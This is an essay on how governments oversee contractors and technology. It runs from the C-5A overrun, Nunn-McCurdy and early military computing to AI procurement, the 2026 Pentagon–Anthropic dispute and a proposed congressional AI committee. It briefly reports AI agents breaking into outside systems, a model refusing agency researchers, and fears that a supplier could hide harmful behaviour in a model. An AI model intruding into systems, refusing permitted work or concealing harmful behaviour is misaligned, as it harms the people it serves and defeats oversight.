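The C-5A was a giant military transport plane that Lockheed began building in 1965 under a contract meant to prevent cost overruns. The Air Force fixed the price of development and production together, before the design was finished, so that Lockheed could not bid low and then raise its price once it was the only supplier. But the contract included a formula that could raise the price of the second batch of aircraft if costs on the first were high. The formula removed much of the pressure to control costs that the fixed price was supposed to create.

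In November 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost analyst for the Air Force, testified to a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Senator William Proxmire asked whether the program might cost $2 billion more than planned, and Fitzgerald said that was about right. By his account in Time's *American Notes*, his superiors then cut him off from cost information on major weapons and had someone investigate his private life. The Air Force also withdrew his job protection, saying he had received it through a computer error, and later abolished his post. He won reinstatement in 1973.

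Fitzgerald could confirm the overrun because the Air Force already knew about it. Its analysts had identified the overrun, but their results had not reached the members of Congress voting on the money, so better accounting would not have solved the problem. Congress needed either a law requiring the Air Force to report such figures or an employee willing to risk his career to disclose them.

The accounts did not reveal the other serious problem, the wing. Lockheed had made it lighter to keep the aircraft within its guaranteed weight. In 1969 a wing cracked during a ground test, and engineers later concluded that the wings would wear out far too soon. The Air Force limited the planes' loads and, in the 1980s, replaced the wings for more than $1 billion. It had already cut its order from 120 aircraft to 81.

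An auditor could have approved every hour of work on that wing without learning whether it was safe, because judging safety requires testing the object until it breaks or finding someone who has. Cost control can also conflict with safety, since a contract that penalizes a company for extra cost or weight may encourage it to remove something the aircraft needs. A buyer who tightens cost control should probably add independent testing at the same time.

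### An automatic alarm for rising costs

In 1981 Senator Sam Nunn proposed requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapon became much more expensive. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, compared this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". The Senate passed the proposal 94 to 0. Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy made the rule permanent in 1982.

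The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* sets out the original thresholds, which were increases in unit cost of more than 15 and more than 25 percent. One of the two measures of unit cost divides all spending on development, procurement and construction by the number of units. Suppose the Air Force plans to spend $2 billion developing an aircraft and $8 billion buying 100 of them, so each one costs $100 million:

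- If the total rises to $12 billion, the unit cost is $120 million, an increase of 20 percent. The Air Force must explain the increase to Congress and name the officials responsible.
- If the total rises to $13 billion, the unit cost is $130 million, an increase of 30 percent. The Secretary of Defense must also certify that the aircraft is essential, that no cost-effective alternative exists, that the new estimate is reasonable, and that the managers can control further growth.

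If the reports were late, the Pentagon could not commit more money to the program unless the two Armed Services Committees agreed.

After a program's first year, the original law measured cost growth against the previous year's report. Costs could therefore rise by 14 percent a year without ever crossing the threshold, and after five years the $100 million aircraft would cost about $193 million. The defense law for fiscal 2006 closed this gap by adding a comparison with the original estimate, with thresholds of 30 and 50 percent. The change put eleven more programs in breach.

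The measure can also raise a false alarm. If the Air Force in the example halved its order to 50 aircraft, each would still cost $80 million to buy, but the same $2 billion of development would be spread over fewer aircraft. The unit cost would rise to $120 million although nothing had gone wrong. Something like this happened with the Small Diameter Bomb, even though the price per bomb fell.

Since 2009 the Nunn-McCurdy Act has required the Secretary of Defense to cancel a program with a critical breach unless he certifies it, and he nearly always does. There were 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015, and the Congressional Research Service names three programs that were cancelled after such a breach. In 1983 the Secretary had at most 97 days from the end of the quarter to certify a program, but by 2016 certification could take 195 days or more. A 2025 advocacy fact sheet, *Amend the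 Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, criticizes the law for being reactive and for letting the Secretary reinstate programs however badly they have performed.

The Sentinel nuclear missile is a recent example. Its costs crossed the critical threshold in January 2024, and that July the Pentagon certified it anyway, at about $141 billion, or 81 percent above the earlier estimate. Military Times (2026) reports that the program has to replace more than 600 facilities in five states. According to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), the Pentagon also withdrew the missile's approval for full development, and GAO sees the resulting restructuring as a chance to fix old problems. The law is a poor way to end programs, but it makes the Pentagon publish and explain large cost increases, which nobody had to do for the C-5A.

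### What a contract for AI could include

An agency that pays a company to build an AI system can ask for all the traditional rights, including cost records, design reviews and a place for its own staff on the company's premises. It mostly loses these rights when it buys a finished commercial service. Since 1994 federal law has encouraged agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and it generally exempts those purchases from the requirement for certified cost data. Agencies also normally rely on the seller's own quality checks. Relying on those checks makes sense for office chairs, because thousands of other customers would notice a defect, but it makes less sense for an AI model that might help with a cyberattack only when asked in an unusual way, because most customers would never discover the problem.

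In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced that federal agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for one dollar for a year. DuPont had also charged one dollar, but for running a plant that the government owned, paid for and could enter at any time. The 2025 deals gave agencies the use of products whose training the government had not funded and whose records it had no right to inspect. The seller can also change such a product or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

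Cost audits would not help much here. The rights to inspect, reject and withhold payment are more useful, and an agency could write several of them into an ordinary purchase:

- The company gives notice before it changes the model, and keeps the old version available while the agency tests the new one.
- Government evaluators can test the model with its safeguards switched off, and can see the company's own test results in full.
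- The company reports serious incidents within a few days, even if they happened inside the company or to another customer.
- The agency can suspend use and payment if the model fails an agreed test.

Companies could accept the first and last of these fairly easily. They would resist the others more, because a model without safeguards is dangerous to share and an incident elsewhere may embarrass them. A supplier with plenty of other customers can also refuse the sale. An agency that commissions a special version for military or intelligence work has more bargaining power and should ask for more.

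Someone in the government has to be able to run the tests and understand the results. The Bell Report described the same problem, but the gap in pay is now much larger. The company's employees can help, and federal law already protects contractors' staff who tell Congress, GAO or an inspector general about gross waste or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That is better protection than Fitzgerald had, and the agency can easily remind a supplier's engineers that they have it.

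A contract could also copy the useful part of Nunn-McCurdy by requiring the company to notify the agency whenever a new model's score on a test of, say, hacking ability rose by more than an agreed amount. The company should compare each new model with the one the agency originally approved. If it compared each version only with the one before, a series of modest updates could produce a far more dangerous model without triggering a report.

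## The government as main customer of computing, and how that influence shrank

In the first two decades of electronic computing, the armed forces were the largest customers and sometimes the only ones. The government could write strict terms into its contracts only because nearly every seller wanted its business. No agency licensed computers or inspected the companies that made them, so the government shaped the industry mostly by deciding what to buy.

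### Computers built for the military

In June 1943 the Army hired the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers. The Army needed firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate the path of one shell, and ENIAC would take about 30 seconds. The first contract paid $61,700 for six months of work, and the final cost was about $487,000. The Army's representative on the project, Lieutenant Herman Goldstine, was a mathematician who could follow the engineers' arguments. The war ended before the machine was ready, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

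IBM owed even more to military customers. It built the computers for SAGE, the Air Force's network for tracking enemy bombers, and earned roughly $500 million from the project in the 1950s. According to Kenneth Flamm, an economist who wrote a history of the industry, SAGE and the B-52's bombing and navigation computer together brought in more than half of IBM's computer revenue that decade. At the peak, more than 7,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE. They learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory and connect distant terminals to a central machine, skills IBM later used in an airline reservation system.

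The Pentagon also used its purchases to set standards. In 1959 it brought manufacturers and users together to design a common programming language, COBOL. It then announced that it would not buy or lease a computer without COBOL unless the maker could show that the language would bring no benefit. Most large manufacturers soon offered COBOL, although no law required them to.

This influence was strong but limited to what the government bought. The Air Force could reject a SAGE computer that failed its tests, but it had no say over the computers IBM sold to banks. The Air Force could also buy the wrong thing. By the time SAGE was complete, the Soviet Union was building ballistic missiles, which the network could not stop.

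### Research money with few questions

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon set up in 1958, funded computing research that was not tied to any product order. Its computing office opened in 1962 with only a few staff, who gave large multiyear grants with little paperwork to researchers they trusted, mainly at a handful of universities. Robert Taylor, who ran the office in 1966, said he got about $1 million to start a computer network after a 20-minute talk with ARPA's director. The network, ARPANET, carried its first message in October 1969 and later grew into the Internet.

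Taylor's conversation would count as weak accountability, and Congress voted for ARPA's budget each year but rarely looked at individual grants. But ARPA's managers understood the research, and they could stop funding a group that produced nothing. A committee that demanded detailed plans would probably have funded fewer of the ideas that turned out to matter.

Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, thought the Pentagon was paying for too much research that civilian agencies should support. His amendment to the defense authorization law, signed in November 1969, barred spending on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The next year Congress loosened the rule to require only a potential relationship, as judged by the Secretary of Defense.

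The strict version of the Mansfield Amendment was short-lived, and the Pentagon cancelled relatively few projects because of it. But researchers learned to describe their work in military terms when they applied for money, and ARPA's managers moved toward projects with a clearer use. In 1972 the agency added "Defense" to its name. The amendment showed that Congress could redirect a whole field with one sentence in a spending law, at least while the field depended on military money. However, it required only that research be useful to the military, so a dangerous project with an obvious military purpose would have passed easily.

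### The market for integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on a single chip. The first ones were too expensive for almost everyone except the builders of missiles and spacecraft, who would pay a lot to save weight. The main early uses were the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer. In a 1971 book on the semiconductor industry, the economist John Tilton compiled figures for total sales and the government's share, which includes military and space purchases. The last column below multiplies the two.

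| Year | US sales ($ million) | Average price | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% | 15 |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% | 35 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 57 |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% | 78 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% | 98 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 115 |

The government's chip purchases were nearly thirty times as large in 1968 as in 1962, but its share of the market fell from 100% to little more than a third. It lost influence because other customers began buying chips, partly as a result of its own early orders. Those orders gave manufacturers experience and a reason to expand, and falling prices made chips affordable for ordinary computers.

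Apollo's engineers also tested chips strictly and rejected whole batches, which pushed suppliers to make more reliable chips. In 1963, a manufacturer had to accept this because it had almost no other customers. By 1968, it could have sold most of its output to companies with less strict requirements.

### A central buyer for federal computers

By the early 1960s federal agencies were renting about a thousand computers, and each made its own arrangements. In 1963 GAO reported that buying 523 of them instead of renting would save about $148 million over five years. Agencies had had this choice since 1956, when an antitrust settlement required IBM to sell its machines as well as rent them. GAO also found that agencies considered only their own needs, so one might return a rented machine that another could have used cheaply. GAO recommended that a central office manage the whole stock.

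The Brooks Act of 1965, sponsored by Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, made the General Services Administration (GSA) the buyer of general-purpose computers for the whole government. An agency that wanted one had to go through GSA or get its permission to buy separately. The Bureau of the Budget set policy, and the Bureau of Standards worked on technical standards. In 1981 Congress exempted many military and intelligence systems from the act.

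Brooks wanted central buying to lower prices and increase competition, but it also made agencies' plans easier for the public to notice. In 1974 GSA and the Agriculture Department proposed a large shared computer network called FEDNET. Members of Congress and Vice President Gerald Ford objected that it could connect personal records from many agencies, and GSA dropped most of the plan. If each agency had bought its own part of the network, opponents would have had much more trouble finding it.

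The approvals took time, though. In 1993 the Clinton administration's review of government operations found that agencies needed an average of 49 months to buy a major computer system, compared with 13 months for private companies. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a machine chosen at the start would arrive with about a quarter of the power the same money could then buy. The Brooks Act caused only part of the delay. Losing bidders also filed protests, and agencies often planned badly or changed their requirements.

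Congress repealed the act in 1996, in a law later named the Clinger-Cohen Act. Agencies got back the power to buy their own computers, and their new chief information officers became responsible for planning. A central buyer had seemed more sensible in 1965, when computers were rare and expensive. By the 1990s they were on almost every desk, and the private market was too large for federal rules to shape much.

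### Rules for buying AI

Federal agencies now buy AI separately under shared rules. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test AI before using it in decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. In a companion memorandum on purchasing, the office told agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training public models on nonpublic government data without permission. In December 2025 it added that contracts for language models must require truthful and politically neutral answers.

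The April memoranda do not cover national security systems, which include weapons and military command networks. The Pentagon has its own policy for these systems. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". This put him in conflict with Anthropic, which was already supplying the military.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

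The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the facts neither side contested. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

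Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military was asking Claude to do, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

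In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

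Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the designation,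 emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

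Lin blocked the government's measures in March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk, and that the law did not let Hegseth ban military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

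The government's technical argument changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The evidence showed that the company had no access to a model once the military installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it, and officials had not explained why these tests would miss it. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

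The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the 2018 act, reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. It held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The judges pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. People could die if an AI model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

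Some of this evidence seems thin. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The majority had a stronger argument about training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim about tampering with installed models, but that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply new versions. A company influences what its model will refuse to do, and a test may not reveal every refusal. But this is true of every supplier, so it is a better reason for the Pentagon to test models carefully than to exclude one company.

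The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 act required conduct worse than a disagreement over terms. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The appeals court concluded that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, which supports the government's position. But the refusal alone does not easily explain why Hegseth banned private companies from dealing with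 Anthropic, or why Michael was still negotiating after the designation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 18, the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, a fairly small number to extrapolate from.

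Lin's order against the broader measures remains in force, and so does the designation under the 2018 act. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts and tell contractors to remove it from their military work. According to Mondaq, contractors need to act only when a contracting officer instructs them in writing.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's democratic argument is that voters choose the President and Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Michael said Anthropic's leaders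 had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits, which is worrying because a commander should not have to telephone a company in the middle of an attack.

At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, added that Anthropic might invent further limits later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A buyer that expects to depend on a product for years can reasonably worry about this, though a contract could fix the limits for its whole term.

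Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that a seller may refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong, and that the buyer can then go elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the judges the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude. The company also had a reasonable point about the word "lawful". The executive branch often decides for itself what surveillance law permits, sometimes in secret, and Congress wrote much of that law before anyone could use AI to search millions of people's records.

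The Pentagon has the better argument about its own purchases, because it shouldn't have to buy a model with limits it dislikes. Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose another supplier. But Anthropic is more persuasive about the punishment, since a supplier's right to refuse a contract term gives it little protection if the government can respond by cutting it off from unrelated customers.

Neither side's position offers the public much accountability. Anthropic's limits depended on a contract, and the company could not check whether the Pentagon was following it. Under "all lawful uses," citizens would have to trust the Pentagon's reading of the law. Congress could settle the dispute over both uses openly by voting on whether to write limits into the annual defense law. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain his decision to congressional committees, but in his letters to them he did not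 describe what milder measures he had considered. The public learned far more from the lawsuits, which forced the government to produce its four-page memorandum and defend it.

### How much a customer can demand

In August 2026 Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon allowed the department to spend at most $200 million over two years, and other leading developers received awards with the same ceiling. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, it would have paid Anthropic an average of $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue at the July rate.

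SAGE and the B-52 computer once provided more than half of IBM's computer revenue. By contrast, all of Anthropic's contracts with government agencies account for less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The Pentagon could threaten to stop buying from Anthropic, but the lost sales would have barely reduced its revenue.

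The government's threat to Anthropic's other customers was much more serious. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with questions or concerns about them. The government therefore still had a lot of power over a company that barely needed its money. Most of that power came from its hold over thousands of contractors, some of which also used Claude, and from the damage an official warning does to a company's reputation. Lin ruled that the widest version of the threat was illegal, but the appeals court let the Pentagon keep a substantial part of it.

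On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Investors did not seem very frightened. The shares had fallen that morning but were still slightly above their initial price, valuing the company at well over $1 trillion. Michael also claimed that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

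A larger share of the market would give the government more influence over AI, but it would use that influence to get what it needs, which might not be safer AI. Apollo's engineers demanded chips that worked, which helped later buyers who wanted the same thing. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and it pressed Anthropic to remove two that the company considered important for safety. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals ruling may let agencies use the 2018 act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Developers that hope to sell to the military now have a commercial reason to promise fewer restrictions.

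## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and proposals for an AI committee

A government that buys too little AI to influence its makers can still pass laws about them and demand their records. In Congress, many committees share these powers. Slate's *Congress Is Not Set Up to Rein In Big Tech* (2023) counted at least ten hearings on AI in about three months, before eight different committees or subcommittees. By contrast, in 1946 Congress gave the whole subject of atomic energy to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), whose 18 members controlled nuclear legislation for most of the next thirty years. In 2026 several senators proposed a dedicated committee for AI, though most of them seemed to want something much weaker than the JCAE.

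### Eighteen members with one subject

*9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of whether Congress should copy the JCAE, describes the committee's structure. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. They voted as a single body, so nine representatives and one senator could in principle outvote the other eight senators. Members could serve indefinitely and did not have to give up another committee seat to join, so few left.

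Both chambers had to send the JCAE every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy. The committee could also write bills and report them to the House and Senate for a vote, a power no other permanent joint committee has had in modern times. The two chambers therefore usually started from the same text. If they still passed different versions, members of the JCAE negotiated the compromise. Congress needed such a negotiation for only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills.

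The committee had about 20 staff members when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Its staff held security clearances, and it could also borrow experts from government agencies. The committee could issue subpoenas, but to use them it had to know roughly what to ask for. The 1946 law gave it a more useful power by requiring the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed", which put the AEC at fault if it failed to mention something important. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and told all other agencies to answer the committee's questions on the subject.

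Despite these powers, the JCAE became strong only gradually. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, found it fairly passive until late 1949. The AEC also had a permanent authorization at first, so the committee had no regular bill in which to set conditions. From 1954 the AEC needed the committee's authorization for new construction, and by 1963 for everything it did. The committee never controlled the money, and it clashed with the House Appropriations Committee, which reportedly saw it as an "irresponsible newcomer".

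### Thirty days to object

The JCAE could also delay the AEC's decisions. From 1951, if the AEC wanted to share secret nuclear data with another country, it had to submit the plan to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later added waiting periods for other decisions, including international agreements and long contracts for electricity. For some military agreements, it also gave the two chambers a legislative veto, which let them block the deal by a resolution that did not go to the President.

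People often also use that term for the waiting periods, but most of those periods gave the committee no formal right to refuse. It could object, hold a hearing or start work on a bill. The AEC often gave way without a formal dispute because it knew it would soon need the same members to authorize its projects.

The Dixon-Yates contract of 1954 shows the use and the weakness of a waiting period. The AEC's uranium plants consumed a lot of electricity, much of it from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration did not want the TVA to build another power station, so it arranged for the AEC to sign a 25-year contract with a company formed by two private utility executives, Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates. The company would build a plant in Arkansas and supply the TVA's customers. Many Democrats regarded this as an attack on public power.

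The House had already finished its work for the year, and Democrats had just won the midterm elections. The 30-day wait would therefore have run in January 1955, under a Democratic majority. But the law let the committee waive it, and on November 13, 1954, the committee's ten Republicans outvoted its eight Democrats to do so. In January the new Democratic majority voted, again by ten to eight, to withdraw the waiver and recommend cancelling the contract. The AEC maintained that the contract was valid.

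In February Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, who was not on the committee, revealed the most damaging fact, which was that a consultant to the budget bureau on the project also worked for the bank expected to arrange its financing. Eisenhower cancelled the contract in July, after the city of Memphis decided to build its own power plant. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the consultant's conflict of interest made the contract unenforceable, so the government owed the company nothing.

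A waiting period protected the public only when the committee's majority wanted to use it. The committee had the contract and the staff to examine it, but its Republican members chose to proceed quickly.

### What Chadha allows

The Supreme Court ended the formal legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House did. The Court held by seven votes to two that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which made its vote legislation. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both chambers and go to the President, who can veto it.

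A resolution by one chamber, or a vote by a single committee, fails both requirements. A resolution that passes both chambers but never reaches the President fails the second. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the veto had let Congress give agencies broad powers without losing all control over them, and that the ruling would invalidate it in nearly 200 laws.

The Congressional Research Service concluded that the ruling would presumably deny a modern joint committee one of the JCAE's strongest tools. The ruling does bar the veto itself, but the Court left alone laws that require an agency to report a decision and wait while Congress considers passing a law against it. In 1985 Congress adopted this approach for nuclear agreements with other countries, so blocking one now requires a resolution that goes to the President.

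Congress could require an agency to notify a committee 30 days before approving a very capable AI model or lifting a restriction on one. The committee would have time to question officials and warn the public, but it could not stop the decision by its own vote. If the President supported the decision and vetoed a bill to block it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him, probably within a few weeks.

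### A well-informed enthusiast

The JCAE was very good at getting information. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the military had and where they were only after he joined the JCAE in 1971. Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chairman in 1953, withheld some information, saying that he was advising the President in confidence. The committee fought him for years, and he declined a second term in 1958. Its senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

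The members also became experts, partly because they stayed so long. Green and Rosenthal considered the JCAE probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. They thought that without it the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy and its technology would have been less advanced. Other observers credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it.

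These are odd achievements for an overseer. The committee's members shared what Green and Rosenthal called a "positive sense of mission", and they used their knowledge mostly to push a cautious AEC to build more. They refused to accept budget limits that ruled out projects they wanted. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the AEC and the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine program. The submarines were a success, so the committee's enthusiasm did not always lead to bad decisions. But few members would have supported someone who doubted the need for another reactor or warhead.

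General Groves's wartime committee had been just as committed to its project. More unusually, the JCAE also helped make many of the AEC's decisions, which gave its members a reason not to investigate those decisions later. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which matters belonged to the committee and which to the agency.

Other members of Congress could not easily scrutinize nuclear policy themselves, because the JCAE did much of its work in secret and kept the most sensitive information to itself. It held some important public hearings, for example on radioactive fallout, but the House and Senate usually received one finished proposal and few facts with which to challenge it. The committee and the executive settled many other important questions in private, so these never reached the House or Senate.

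### How the committee ended

The JCAE's influence depended on its members agreeing. By the early 1970s some had begun to worry about reactor safety, while others wanted to turn it into a general energy committee. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the agency's staff without the approval the committee expected to give, and the divided members could not stop her.

Critics objected that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress voted in 1974 to split it up. The same year, the House let another committee oversee civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, called the JCAE a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The House's Democratic majority took away the JCAE's legislative power in January 1977, and both chambers voted to abolish it that August.

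The JCAE's exclusive control probably helped bring about its end. Members of Congress who cared about nuclear waste or the spread of nuclear weapons could work on these problems through the committee only if its members agreed with them, so they had good reason to want it gone.

### The attempt to copy it in 2004

The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001, attacks thought Congress was overseeing the intelligence agencies badly. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* quotes its view that the existing committees "lack the power, influence and sustained capability" for the job. In July 2004 the commission suggested a joint committee modeled on the JCAE or, failing that, one committee in each chamber that controlled both the agencies' programs and their money.

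A senior aide to Senate Republicans told Roll Call that a joint committee would weaken oversight. The aide said that nobody wanted to serve on one and that even the JCAE had not been very effective. The claim about the JCAE conflicts with nearly every other account, but the broader criticism of joint committees has more support. The few that remained by 2004 had almost no role in writing laws, because each chamber had taken its powers back.

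The Congressional Research Service gave better reasons to doubt that Congress could reproduce the JCAE. Most legislators in the 1950s knew little about atomic energy and were content to follow the committee, whereas nearly all legislators in 2004 had strong opinions about terrorism, and many had relevant expertise. The JCAE also never had to work while different parties controlled the House and Senate. The two intelligence committees already had the right to be "fully and currently informed", the exact wording of the 1946 law, so if they were still badly informed, that wording alone was clearly not enough.

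Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have required Congress to adopt one of the commission's two options. A working group of 22 senators, including Chuck Schumer of New York, studied the question. In October 2004 the Senate made smaller changes to its committees and did not create a joint one.

### The proposals of 2026

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders on September 9, 2026, to create a bipartisan select committee on AI in the next Congress. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request on September 24. MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján cited the July incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. He wanted the committee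 to hold hearings, bring in technical expertise, develop recommendations and coordinate work that many committees were doing separately. His letter did not specify the committee's membership or exact jurisdiction.

House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The same article reports that earlier working groups and committees had produced little more than outlines for AI laws.

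After the Democrats won both chambers in November, the idea became part of a contest for the Senate leadership. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Schumer, who had led the Senate Democrats for almost a decade. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggesting a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Hickenlooper 2026). He also thought it would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", an argument unlikely to persuade Republicans to join a committee.

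Van Hollen proposed a joint committee instead. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that it would include both parties, hear from a range of experts and work on legislation, while existing committees would also oversee the industry. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, suggested a joint committee set up specially for AI in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The think tank's main concern is automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

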